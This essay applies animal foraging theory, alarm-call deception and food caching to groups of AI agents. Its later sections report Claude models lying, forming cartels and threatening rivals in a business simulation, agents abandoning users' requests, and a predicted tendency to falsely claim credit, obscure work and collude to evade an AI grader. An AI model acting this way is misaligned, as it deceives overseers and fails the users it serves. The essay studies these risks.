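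Even so, behaviors reached the maximum level of refinement in 60% of the simulations that allowed refinement. The top four entries all refined behaviors, but only under restricted conditions. The simplest copying rule, to observe once and then exploit that behavior for life, did worse than the best refining entries while refinement was low but could invade them once refinement was high. The winning entry switched to much the same rule when it estimated that little was left to improve.

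The populations also ended up using very few behaviors. Once one behavior had been improved many times, hardly any new one could compete with it, so agents had little reason to look for alternatives. A shared library of AI skill files could narrow in the same way if agents improved only the most popular file. Miu and colleagues note that human societies protect refiners with institutions such as intellectual property, which can also slow the spread of improvements.

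### Markets and shared experiments

Economists found similar problems in markets, where traders can learn from each other's research by watching prices. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) models traders who can either pay for information about an asset or just watch its price. When informed traders get good news, they buy, which raises the price, and the others can infer the news from the rise.

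When information is costly, there is no equilibrium in which prices reveal all of it. If they did, traders who bought information would have no advantage over those who didn't, and would lose what they paid. Nobody would buy information, so prices would contain none. But then a trader could profit by buying some, so that isn't an equilibrium either.

Grossman and Stiglitz resolve this by adding noise. Random changes in the supply of the asset also move its price, so an uninformed trader can't tell whether a rise reflects good news. Informed traders therefore keep an advantage, and traders buy information until that advantage just covers its cost. The noise works like a finder's share, and more of it leads more traders to pay for information. Unlike Rogers' learners, informed traders lose when others learn what they know, because the others' trades use up the opportunity.

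Free-riding can reduce search even when sharing a discovery doesn't reduce its value. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris (1999) studied agents who divide their time between a safe option and a risky one with an unknown average payoff, and who see one another's results. An agent that tries the risky option alone risks a low payoff from that trial, but the others learn just as much from it, so the group experiments less than it should. An "encouragement effect" reduces this shortfall but doesn't eliminate it: good results now can persuade others to run more trials later, which the first agent can then learn from.

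Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps (2005) simplified the problem in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. Their risky option is either bad and never pays, or good and pays out at random times. A single success proves it is good, and everyone can then use it without reducing anyone else's payoff. Until then, each trial without a success makes the agents more pessimistic.

A lone agent should give up when its estimate of the chance that the option is good falls to

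rs/(rg + λ(g − s))

The safe option pays s per unit of time, and a good risky option pays g on average, with successes arriving at rate λ. The agent discounts future payoffs at rate r. If N agents want to maximize their total payoff, they should replace λ with Nλ, because each trial informs all of them.

Suppose the safe option yields 1, a good risky option yields 2, and r equals λ. A lone agent stops trying the risky option when the chance that it is good falls to one in three. Ten agents maximizing their total payoff should continue until that chance falls to one in twelve. Starting from even odds, the ten together run about three and a half times as many trials as the lone agent. But if each cares only about its own payoff and all ten behave alike, their estimate never falls below one in three. At that point an agent would lose as much by running another trial as it can expect to gain,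 and it ignores the benefit to the other nine.

Ten such agents therefore never run more trials in total than one agent would alone, and they slow down as they approach that limit because each waits for the others to run the next one. Keller, Rady and Cripps found that agents do better if they take turns experimenting. Coding agents that can see one another's failed approaches could face the same problem, with each leaving the next attempt to another.

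### Two learners and a distant reward

Competition can also lead to too much exploration. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) models two learners on a line of sites. Both start at one end, where there is a reward of 1 per time step. A larger reward, R, is at the other end, d steps away, but neither learner knows about it. The sites in between are empty. The rewards never run out, but the learners split a reward when both are at its site.

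Each learner has a fixed exploration rate, ε. At each step, it moves to a random neighboring site with probability ε; otherwise, it moves toward or stays at the best reward it has found so far. A learner that never explores stays at the near reward forever. One that explores a lot is more likely to find the distant reward, but it keeps wandering away after finding it.

A lone learner's best rate of exploring is either zero or some intermediate value. Exploring becomes worthwhile once the distant reward exceeds a threshold, R*, which rises with distance. With two learners, each one's best rate also depends on what the other does, and three kinds of equilibrium are possible.

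Both learners stay at the near reward if R is no more than half of R*. The threshold halves because a learner whose rival stays would get only half of the near reward by staying too, but would have the distant reward to itself by exploring. At somewhat larger values of R, or shorter distances, one learner explores and the other stays, even though the two are identical. At still larger values, both explore. In a narrow range, either of these last two outcomes can be an equilibrium.

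Wolfe and Plotkin's main example falls in that range, with a distant reward of 2.1 and a distance of four steps. Future rewards count for less, at a rate that makes a reward of 1 per step worth 5,000 in total.

| Outcome | Exploration rates | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 0 and 0 | 5,000 |
| Both explore | 0.28 and 0.28 | 9,357 |
| One explores, one stays | 0.30 and 0 | 11,082 |

The pair earns the most when one learner stays and the other explores. Together they collect the near reward at every step, for a total of 5,000, and the explorer adds 6,082 from the distant site without sharing it. When both explore, the near reward often goes uncollected, and they split the distant one whenever they are both there. Their combined payoff is then 84% of what it would be with one explorer.

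Neither learner can fix this alone, because one that stopped exploring would gain only if the other explored slightly more than it does now. Wolfe and Plotkin also simulated learners that adjust their rates in small steps, in whichever direction works better. Both learners ended up exploring from 83% of the pairs of starting rates.

This example is unusual because both learners would be better off with one explorer. Across the rewards and distances that Wolfe and Plotkin tested, between 14% and 48% of cases had an equilibrium that was worse for the pair than another stable outcome, depending on how heavily the learners discounted the future. Both learners would have gained from the change in fewer than 1% of cases. Usually one would have had to accept less, so self-interest would not lead them to the outcome that was better for the pair.

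Wolfe and Plotkin point out that the learner that stays is not a scrounger, because it lives on a separate resource and not on its rival's discovery. Their result is still relevant to agents that watch one another, because they also let each learner know when the other had found the distant reward. The signal could be a deliberate call or the sight of the discovery. A learner that receives it can switch to a second exploration rate.

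In the main example, the only equilibrium is then for both to explore at a rate of 0.36 until one finds the distant reward, after which the other stays at the near one. Their combined payoff is 11,362, which is 21% more than when both explored without a signal and more than any pair of rates could achieve without one. The receiver responds to the signal by staying away from the distant site, because it would have to share the reward there but has the near reward to itself.

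A signal can't help when neither learner explores, because there is no discovery to report. When the problem was that both explored, the signal removed 16 of the 23 cases in which a change would have benefited both learners, but only 133 of the 902 in which the change would have left one of them worse off.

The model covers only two learners, and the signal is automatic, takes no effort to send and is always true. Whether real agents would send it depends on how the receiver responds. A finder in this model benefits when its rival stays away, while a bird that announced its find to a hungry flock would attract scroungers. A learner could also benefit from falsely claiming a discovery to keep its rival at the near reward, then searching for the distant one without competition.

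## When does it pay to hide from observers, or to mislead them?

A finder has a reason to hide only if its observers leave it worse off. Some observers take part of the find, some take nothing, and others help the animal they watch, for example by learning that it is a dangerous rival and keeping away.

McGregor (2005), in *Animal Communication Networks*, argues that animals communicate more often in networks than in pairs. A network is several animals within range of one another's signals, and it can exist wherever signals travel farther than the average distance between neighbors. Biologists had long studied communication as an exchange between one signaler and one receiver, but some signals make more sense once we consider everyone they reach. For example, two people arguing nose to nose don't need to shout to hear each other, but shouting also reaches the crowd around them.

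McGregor, Dabelsteen and Holland (1997), in *Eavesdropping in a territorial songbird communication network*, defined eavesdropping as extracting information from an interaction between others. Birdsong carries across several territories, so a bird that hears two neighbors in a singing contest could learn which is the stronger rival without challenging either. Biologists now call this social eavesdropping. In interceptive eavesdropping, a third party uses a signal to learn about the environment, as when a bird flees at another species' alarm call. According to *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, social eavesdropping often affects the signaler, while interceptive eavesdropping may not. A coding agent that reads a message between two others to find a bug fix is an interceptive eavesdropper. Whether this harms the sender depends on whether it and the eavesdropper are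 competing.

The biologist Alan Grafen objected to the word "eavesdropping" because it suggests secrecy, whereas an animal that has just won a fight may benefit if others know about it. In McGregor's book, Torben Dabelsteen considers whether signalers could avoid the harm of eavesdropping by leaving their identity out of their signals. Anonymity might protect a singer's reputation, but it wouldn't protect a food find, because a scrounger only needs to know where the food is.

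An animal can adjust to observers only if it knows they are there. Visual signals reach only animals in the line of sight, so a signaler can usually see who is watching. Sounds also reach listeners that the caller can't see. An agent that writes to a public repository is more like the caller, since it usually can't tell who will read its work.

Observers learn from signals and also from cues, which animals produce inadvertently. Étienne Danchin and three colleagues reviewed the evidence on cues in 2004 and argued that animals' use of them can lead to cultural evolution. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) add in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* that a cue often affects the animal that produces it, so natural selection should act on the cue. For example, mice can't cross a forest floor silently, but they can evolve to avoid the noisiest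 ground.

### What hiding is worth

The food-sharing formula can show how much a finder gains by hiding. In the flock of ten birds, the finder eats 4 of the 20 seeds in each find, then splits the other 16 with seven scroungers. Suppose hiding the find for a while lets the finder eat D more seeds before the others arrive, but it loses the equivalent of h seeds through the effort.

With s scroungers, the finder would have received a fraction 1/(s + 1) of those D seeds anyway, as its portion of what the group shared. Its gain before subtracting the effort is therefore

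D − D/(s + 1) = D·s/(s + 1)

Hiding is worthwhile when the gain from it is more than h, the effort it takes, measured in seeds. If D is 4 and there are seven scroungers, the gain is 4 × 7/8 = 3.5 seeds, so the finder should hide its find if h is less than 3.5. This condition and the figures below are simple arithmetic based on the 1991 model, not published results.

The first few scroungers account for most of the gain from hiding. Hiding gains the finder 2 seeds when there is one scrounger and 3 when there are three, and it can't gain the finder more than 4, however many there are.

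Now suppose that all three producers hide every find, at a cost of 1 seed each time. Before any bird changes tactics, a producer's net intake rises from 6 seeds to 8.5, while a scrounger's falls from 6 to 4.5. Some scroungers then do better by searching. The two tactics yield the same return again when the proportion of producers is

(a + D − h)/(F − h) + 1/G

where F is the size of a find, a is the original finder's share and G is the size of the group. In the example this is 7/19 + 1/10, or about 47%, up from 30%. Each bird's net intake is then about 8.9 seeds instead of 6. Hiding would still be worthwhile for each producer, because with just over five scroungers left it gains about 3.4 seeds for a cost of 1.

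Even the remaining scroungers eat more than they did before anyone hid food, because the larger finder's share leads more birds to search. Hiding itself takes effort and produces no food. The calculation assumes that scroungers don't respond by watching more closely. If they did, producers might have to work harder to hide each find, and the extra effort on both sides could use up the gain.

### Why hiding information is different

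Hiding a find may not bring the same gain when the find is information. In the formula, the D seeds are food that others would have eaten. If copying a discovery takes nothing from its finder, D is zero and any effort spent hiding it is wasted. The individual learners in Rogers' example earn 0.8 no matter how many others copy them, so they have no reason to hide what they learn.

More searching may not help the group either. Suppose five coding agents, working for customers who don't compete, need the same bug fix. The fix adds 10 to each agent's payoff, searching for it subtracts 4, and hiding it subtracts 1. The group gains 46 if one agent finds the fix and publishes it, but only 29 if the finder hides it and the other four each search for it. Unlike additional searchers in the flock, who find additional seeds, these four only find the same fix.

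Hiding can increase useful search when agents compete, because the finder loses something when others copy it, and the head start it gains by hiding can make the search worthwhile. Hiding can also help when there are many different things to discover, since agents that can't copy one another may find more of them. Secrecy is most wasteful when every agent needs the same answer and no one loses by sharing it.

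### Robots that learned to stay dark

Mitri and colleagues tested whether concealment would evolve without anyone designing it. They simulated small mobile robots in a three-by-three-meter arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Each robot could emit blue light that the others could see.

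The experiment used 100 groups of ten robots. Each robot had 33 genes, initially random, that determined how it moved and when it lit up. After each generation, the researchers selected the 20% of robots with the highest individual scores, recombined and mutated their genes, and assigned the offspring to groups at random. They ran this process for 500 generations and repeated it 20 times.

In one version, the robots had to emit blue light at random half the time. As they got better at finding the food and staying there, more of the blue light came from near the food. The light had become a cue, and later generations evolved to move toward it. This hurt the robots already at the food, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and robots sometimes pushed one another away.

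In the other version, the genes also controlled the blue light. The researchers measured how well the light indicated the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.12 by generation 16, then fell sharply as robots evolved to emit less light, especially near food. Staying dark took no effort, so h in the formula was zero, and even a small gain should have favored staying dark.

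Yet not all the robots hid the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near food, while 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. The robots also remained slightly attracted to blue light. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light became less informative, robots evolved to pay less attention to it, so a robot that lit up near food attracted fewer competitors and lost less. Selection against lighting up near food therefore weakened, and mutations kept bringing the behavior back.

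The evidence for this explanation is moderate. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to the light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 repetitions. The researchers also cut the mutation and recombination rates to a hundredth of their original values halfway through. The robots then lit up near food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but the light remained just as informative because they had become better foragers and more of them gathered at the food.

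The groups were random, so a robot that helped its neighbors did not help its relatives. According to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, robots can evolve to help relatives they share information with, even when helping puts them at some disadvantage. The 2009 result therefore applies to agents that compete for individual rewards, and we shouldn't expect the same concealment in a team that shares one reward.

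### Birds that hide food from thieves

Many birds and mammals cache food, storing it to eat later, and thieves that see where it goes can come back for it. *The Case for Animal Privacy in the Design of Technologically Supported Environments* reports that gray squirrels space their caches more widely when observed and turn away from the observers as they dig. Rooks hide food carefully when other rooks are around, but take less care if those rooks are busy caching their own. This would make sense if a rook can't both cache and watch, much as a finch can't both search and watch.

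A scrub-jay, a North American relative of the crow, often prefers to hide food in shade, behind a barrier or far from an observer. If it can't avoid being seen, it may move the food later. *Effects of experience and social context on prospective caching strategies by scrub jays* (Emery and Clayton, 2001) studied this behavior in seven jays that had previously stolen from other birds. The jays hid worms in trays of sand, either in view of another jay or in private. Three hours later they got the tray back, along with a new one, and could eat the worms or hide them again. No other bird could see them then, so any difference in their behavior had to come from the earlier session.

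| Test | Recovered worms that jays hid again, if watched earlier | If alone earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First series, in California | 44% | 6% |
| Repeat with the same birds, in England | 28% | 8% |
| Watched and private trays returned together | 45% | 4% |

The jays that had been watched mostly moved their worms to new places. The last test also suggests that they remembered which tray another bird had seen, since they had used both trays within a short time.

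Emery then tested seven jays that had watched others cache but had never stolen. They rarely re-hid their worms, whether or not another bird had watched them cache. Seven other jays, which had stolen food without seeing it hidden, behaved like the original thieves. The experiment suggests that a jay starts protecting its caches from observers after it has stolen food itself. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* sums this up as "it takes a thief to know a thief". Each group had only seven birds.

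### Do the birds know what others can see?

The jays may behave this way because they understand that a bird that saw the food knows where it is, or because they have learned a rule, such as moving food after being watched. *After 150 years of watching* points out that both explanations depend on the same kind of experience. Either way, the jays would behave similarly in familiar situations, but a bird that understands seeing should also cope with situations for which it has no rule.

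van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, proposed a simpler explanation based on stress. They built a "virtual bird" that caches more when it feels stressed and has an imperfect memory. An observer causes stress, so the bird moves its food around during the first session. Later it confuses the places it has used, looks in empty ones and becomes stressed again, which makes it hide more food. The virtual birds reproduced the pattern in Emery's results even though they didn't remember whether another bird had watched them.

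Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested with eight jays whether stress explains re-caching. They let each jay hide nuts in a tray, secretly removed them all and then gave the bird 40 more. If missing food causes stress and stress causes caching, the jays should have hidden more nuts than after getting back a tray that had never held food, but they didn't. In a separate test, jays hid nuts in the same tray during a watched session and a private one, and later moved more of the nuts they had hidden while watched than of those they had hidden in private.

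These results are strong evidence against the stress model, which does not obviously explain why a jay would treat two nuts in the same tray differently. But Thom and Clayton did not count how often the jays moved food during the first session, so they couldn't rule out every effect of stress. They also gave the jays new nuts after the theft, which tests the model only if hiding new food and moving old food have the same cause, as van der Vaart and colleagues assume.

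The jays might still be responding to the sight of another bird's head or eyes. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tried to rule this out with ravens. They taught ravens to look through a peephole to find out where a person had hidden cheese in the next room, and nine of ten learned to do it. They then gave each raven food to hide while a loudspeaker in the empty room next door played the sounds of another raven.

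When a peephole was open, the ravens finished their caches sooner and returned less often to improve them than when they could hear other ravens but all openings were closed. They behaved much as they did when another raven could see them through a window. No raven had ever watched them through the peephole, so they couldn't have learned a specific rule about it. However, they didn't reliably cache out of the peephole's view. They made an average of 2.78 caches out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only nine ravens.

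The evidence is weaker for Eurasian jays. Legg and Clayton (2014), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers*, found that these birds put more of their food behind an opaque barrier when another jay was present. Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, ran five experiments, including repeats of earlier work, and mostly failed to find such effects. In one, seven jays could hide nuts in or out of an observer's view. If they were protecting their caches, they should have hidden more nuts out of view when the observer still wanted that kind of nut. The median jay put 17% out of view in that case, compared with 50% when the observer had eaten its fill, though the difference was not statistically significant.

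Clayton was an author of both Eurasian jay studies, so the later one wasn't the work of a hostile laboratory. Zeiträg and Jacobs (2021), in *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, conclude that Eurasian jays fail to consider another jay's point of view. That goes a little further than the data, since tests on seven birds can easily miss a modest effect. There is good evidence that scrub-jays move food after others watch them hide it, but less agreement about why, or about how many related species protect their food in the same way.

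### When to believe a cue

Hiding deprives observers of information, while misleading gives them false information and works only if they act on it. Suppose an observer gains g by acting on an honest cue, loses l by acting on a false one, and gets nothing if it ignores the cue. If a fraction p of the cues are honest, acting on them yields pg − (1 − p)l on average. The observer should therefore act only if

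p > l/(g + l)

For example, a coding agent might save 30 minutes by following a true report of a fix and waste 10 minutes by following a false one. It should follow such reports as long as more than a quarter of them are true, so it can tolerate up to three false reports for every true one (the ratio g/l). If a false report wasted 90 minutes, it should follow them only if more than three-quarters were true.

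Deception stops working when it becomes too common. A rare lie does well because most signals are honest, which gives observers good reason to believe it. Each additional lie lowers the honest fraction, and once that fraction is too low for signals to be worth believing, observers who can't tell senders apart should ignore them all. One sender's lies can therefore make observers stop trusting honest senders.

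Whether a deceiver can still benefit after observers stop believing it depends on what it wants. One that needs observers to react, such as a bird trying to scare others away from food, gains nothing. A producer that lays false trails to protect its finds may still benefit, because observers who no longer trust any trail also stop following the real ones. Its finds are then as safe as if it had successfully hidden them, but honest finders that want to attract others can no longer do so.

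### False alarms

The best-studied case of deception for food is that of the fork-tailed drongo, a bird of southern Africa. Drongos follow other animals, including meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and give alarm calls when they see a predator. Because of these warnings, the other animals can spend more time looking for food. But when one of them finds something large, a drongo may give a false alarm and take the food once the finder runs for cover.

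*Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) describes a study of 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. Stolen food made up 23% of their intake by weight. Of the 51 types of call that researchers had recorded in drongos' false alarms, 45 imitated the alarm calls of other species. Individual drongos used between 9 and 32 types.

To test whether imitation helps, the researchers first gave each of 20 babblers a piece of food, played recorded drongo calls and timed how long the bird took to start feeding again. The babblers stayed away from their food longer after an imitated alarm than after the drongo's own alarm. It made no difference whether the drongo was imitating a babbler or a starling, so the advantage doesn't come only from using the victim's own alarm call. Flower suggests that starlings may be reliable callers, in which case a drongo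 that imitates them benefits from the babblers' trust in starlings.

In a second experiment, on repeated false alarms, the researchers played three alarm calls, 20 minutes apart, to each of 22 babblers. When all three calls were the same, the babblers' response became shorter. When the third call was of a different type, they responded for about as long as before. This held whether the change was from the drongo's own alarm to an imitated one or the reverse, so one call being more frightening can't explain the result.

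Wild drongos appear to take advantage of this. In 151 repeat attempts to steal from the same target, drongos changed their call about three-quarters of the time. They were more likely to change calls after a failure, and those that did were more likely to succeed on the next attempt. The last two results were only just statistically significant. They also come from observation, so the drongos may have changed calls in situations where they were more likely to succeed anyway. The playback experiment gives stronger evidence that changing calls works.

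Changing calls weakens the limit on deception because victims seem to judge each type of call separately. When victims stop responding to one call, a drongo can switch to another. Flower notes that victims could eventually learn to ignore all of a drongo's calls. The researchers also warn against assuming that drongos understand what their victims believe, since a bird could do all this by changing calls whenever the last one failed.

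It makes sense for drongos' victims to flee when they hear an alarm. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* reports that drongos give about three false alarms for every true one. At that rate, an animal should flee if escaping a real predator is worth more than three times as much as the meal it might lose, which is probably the case when the predator could kill it. However, drongos give false alarms when their victims have food worth stealing, so fewer than a quarter of alarms may be true at those moments, and an animal that took this into account would be harder to fool.

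Whether deception pays also depends on the other ways an animal can get food. A University of Cape Town account of the research describes drongos robbing more than 25 species of bird, sometimes by force. They used false alarms most often to take small items from species larger than themselves, which were better at defending their food.

### Other explanations and defenses

Deceptive alarms are much less common than honest ones among animals in general, according to The Conversation's *Cunning drongo cries wolf in the ‘language’ of other species*. A call given with no predator nearby may be a mistake or mean something else. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* found that these monkeys gave more false alarms when competition for food was high, as expected if the calls were meant to drive rivals away. But the call might also be a general alert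 or a sign of distress, either of which could be more common during competition. The researchers had not run the playback experiments that could help settle the question.

Animals might also mislead by staying silent. Subordinate great tits sometimes give false alarms to get past dominant birds at a feeder. *Selective selfishness in alarm calling behaviour* raises the possibility that subordinate birds in winter flocks also fail to warn dominant ones about real predators, which could rid them of a competitor. This deception is harder to detect than a false call because a silent bird may not have seen the predator.

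Observers can protect themselves by tracking who is calling. Siberian jays live in territorial groups, and neighbors sometimes intrude and give false warnings to get at food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warnings to wild breeding jays. The jays fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their own group than when it was a neighbor or a stranger. By trusting only callers they have cooperated with, the jays can keep responding to honest warnings without falling for most false ones.

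This defense lets an observer estimate the honest fraction for each sender. It would also work against a drongo that changes its calls, if the victims could recognize the individual bird. Flower suggests that selection may therefore favor deceivers that disguise their identity as well as their signals. A coding agent that works under a developer's name already has such a disguise, even if nobody intended it, because other agents can't easily separate its record from the developer's.

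## Which assumptions about animals hold for AI agents?

A finch that joins another bird's find eats the seeds itself, and its offspring may inherit the tendency to join. An AI agent acts for a user, and a developer's training shaped how it acts. The agent, user and developer can have different stakes in whether the agent searches or copies. For example, a user who pays for tokens may want the agent to copy a peer's fix, but an agent whose instructions mention only speed has no particular reason to save tokens.

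An agent can also stop pursuing its user's goal during a task. In one run of Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, two agents abandoned their users' requests after losing a contest that the agents themselves had arranged.

Rewards during training can also affect whether an AI agent copies others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as strengthening "cognitive patterns", the computations inside a model that influence its actions, when the resulting behavior earns reward. Training could therefore strengthen a habit of copying whether or not the agent has any goal that copying serves, and the habit could persist in a job where copying is no longer useful.

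The choice of payoff strongly affects how many birds search at equilibrium. The table shows this number for the flock of ten birds with finds of 20 seeds, depending on how much the birds value one another's intake. The figures are simple arithmetic using exact counts from the 1991 model, not published results.

| What each bird maximizes | Birds searching | Seeds found in one round |
|---|---|---|
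| Its own intake minus the average of the others' | 3 | 60 |
| Its own intake | 4 | 80 |
| Its own intake plus half of everyone else's | 8 | 160 |
| The whole flock's intake | 10 | 200 |

Evolution largely settles which row applies to a flock. Developers can influence which row applies to their agents by choosing what to reward.

### Searching and watching at once

In the standard model, an animal can't search and watch others at the same time. A single agent faces a similar limit if both activities use the same token budget, but its owner may be able to avoid it. Anthropic points out that an agent can be "forked", or duplicated, at will, so one copy can search while another reads rivals' commits. The owner still pays for both copies, but if reading takes few tokens, watching will take little away from searching, and the group will behave more as the information-sharing view predicts.

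Forking also means that the number of players isn't fixed. When scroungers split a find equally, an owner with three scroungers gets three portions.

Copying may save agents less work than it seems to. Anthropic notes that passing on context takes agents about as much work as acting on it. An agent can copy a one-line fix with almost no effort, but it may have to read a great deal before it can use a peer's half-finished redesign.

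### What moves behavior toward an equilibrium?

An equilibrium predicts behavior only if some process moves the group toward it. Four processes could do so, and they change different things.

| Process | What changes | What counts as payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How common an inherited tendency is | Surviving offspring |
| Learning within a lifetime | One animal's preferences | Food or another reward |
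| Training by reward | The weights that all copies of a model share | The score that the developer assigns |
| Reasoning within one task | One agent's plan | The goal in its instructions |

Suppose five instances of a model train together and one gets more reward by copying the others' results. The resulting update changes the weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds, for all five. Training can therefore teach a rule such as "search unless a peer has already posted a result", but it can't make one instance a producer and another a scrounger unless something in their inputs distinguishes them.

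Learning within a lifetime changes each animal separately, and it lets one animal influence what the others learn. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with five players who repeatedly choose between two actions. A player's payoff is the number of others who chose the opposite action. If everyone chooses at random with even odds, each player earns 2 on average.

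Now suppose that one player always chooses the second action while the other four learn from their payoffs. The learners shift toward the first action until both actions give them the same payoff, which happens when they choose the second action a third of the time. Their payoff is still 2 each, but the player that never changes gets 8/3, or about 2.7. In a producer–scrounger game, an individual that always scrounges could similarly cause the others to learn to search. An AI agent with fixed weights could have this effect on peers that adapt, even if nobody designed it to.

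Reasoning could in principle take agents to an equilibrium without trial and error. The evidence on this comes mostly from public goods games, which test withholding from a common pool rather than scrounging. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), small models from the Qwen 2.5 family played such a game in groups of four for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to each group member. A player therefore earned most by contributing nothing, although the group earned most if everyone contributed everything.

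People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as the game goes on. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and the models still contributed in the last round. Teo concludes that the models recognize a type of game and stick to a response, without updating their beliefs about the other players.

That conclusion may not apply to stronger models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models stopped cooperating in the final round of games with a known end. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering often free-rode, while other models mostly cooperated. More reasoning may therefore bring agents closer to the selfish equilibrium, but these experiments don't show how fast a group would reach it when agents can copy one another.

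### Three ways to train agents together

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Will Anderson (2026) distinguishes three kinds of training for groups of agents. Developers are publicly known to use one of them, in which agents learn to work as subagents under a coordinating agent. Anderson expects more complex forms of training to follow as developers prepare agents for larger tasks.

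In fully cooperative training, all agents share one reward, as in the last row of the flock table, so an agent gains nothing by leaving the search to a peer if the group then finds less. The risk is that agents defer to one another too much. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that subagent training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another in the Hugging Face incident. Limits on tokens and turns also push such agents toward brief messages, which people may find harder to read and monitor.

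Competitive training rewards an agent for doing better than its rivals, as in the first row. A bird in that position searches less because joining another bird's find both feeds it and leaves less for the others. Agents also have more direct ways to hurt a rival. Anthropic's Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened competitors in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run rival businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it trained Claude Opus 4.8 without either, the behavior disappeared. This is unusually direct evidence that changing the training can change how agents treat one another.

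Credit-assigning training gives several agents one task but rewards each according to how much it seems to have contributed. Anderson expects this to encourage agents to free-ride, make false claims of credit, and obscure their work so that others can't steal it. The example is automated research in which every agent can see the others' commits and training reinforces the agents that make the best contributions.

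Suppose an agent earns 10 if a grader judges its commit the best and nothing otherwise. If it commits a strong result plainly, there is a 40% chance that a peer will copy it, add a small improvement and take the reward. The agent could obscure the result by mixing the key change with unrelated edits or describing it vaguely. If that cuts the chance to 10%, its expected reward rises from 6 to 9. Training should strengthen the habit as long as obscuring the work lowers the agent's reward in other ways by less than 3. Like a drongo changing its calls, the agent doesn't have to understand why the habit works.

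Anderson offers no experiment to support this prediction and adds that such training might still improve performance. An agent that finds an idea has good reason to hide it if the grader scores only the final results, but hiding is wasted effort if the grader can trace a copied idea to the agent that had it first, because copying then takes little from the finder.

Adding a second AI grader to look for obscured work may not help. Anderson argues that as long as bad behavior earns a high reward, agents will come under pressure to do it more subtly or to collude in hiding it.

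### Are copies of a model like relatives?

Animals often treat relatives better than strangers because relatives share their genes. Full siblings share about half, so in the simplest models an animal values a sibling's intake half as much as its own. In the flock table, valuing siblings this way raises the number of birds searching from four to eight. Copies of an AI model share all their weights, so if we treat them as extremely close kin, we might expect all ten copies to search.

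This reasoning covers only the animal deciding whether to scrounge. Mathot and Giraldeau (2010), in *Within-group relatedness can lead to higher levels of exploitation*, also considered the producer, which loses the food. A producer loses less, in evolutionary terms, when a sibling takes its food than when a stranger does, so it has less reason to drive the sibling away. Their model predicts that scrounging can be more common among relatives than among strangers if producers tolerate relatives more.

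An experiment with captive zebra finches tested whether producers let relatives take food. Flocks of full siblings scrounged more and fought less than flocks of unrelated birds, which suggests that producers do.

A coding agent can't chase away another agent that scrounges its work, but it can hide the work. If it valued the success of other copies of itself, it would have less reason to hide work from them, and they could scrounge more easily. Open sharing among copies could therefore occur alongside a lot of free-riding.

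However, shared weights alone don't give an agent a reason to help its copies. Genes for helping relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry them too. Another copy's success has no comparable effect on a model's weights unless training rewards that success, and competitive training between copies would instead reward them for beating each other.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models treat copies of themselves differently. In a public goods game of 20 rounds, each model received 10 points per round and chose how many to contribute. The researchers told some models that they were playing against themselves and others that they were playing against "another AI agent".

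In the first version, a model told to value the common good usually contributed less when it believed that its opponent was a copy, while a model told to be selfish usually contributed more. This pattern does not fit a simple kin rule under which models are always more generous to copies. The opponent was in fact a different model, so Long and Teplica also ran games among four real copies. Claude Sonnet 4, when told to value the common good, contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round if it knew that the others were copies. Llama 4 Maverick, when told to be selfish, contributed less, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. These models are now old, but the results give little support for assuming that copies will favor one another as kin.

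### Why identical agents may not divide the work

Copies of an agent make similar choices more reliably than they side with one another. Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When it asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to one another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, agents all betrayed one another at the same time and lowered their total reward.

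The flooded job queue shows how such similarity can be harmful. Frequent requests might have helped one agent get its jobs through, but when all the agents made them, almost no jobs got through.

Anthropic says that agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it and the context they have been given. When all three are similar, agents tend to act alike. Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies.

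A producer–scrounger equilibrium requires some members of a group to search while others don't. If ten agents each had an independent 30% chance of searching, there would be no searcher about 3% of the time. If they all made the same decision, there would be no searcher 70% of the time, and all ten would search the other 30%.

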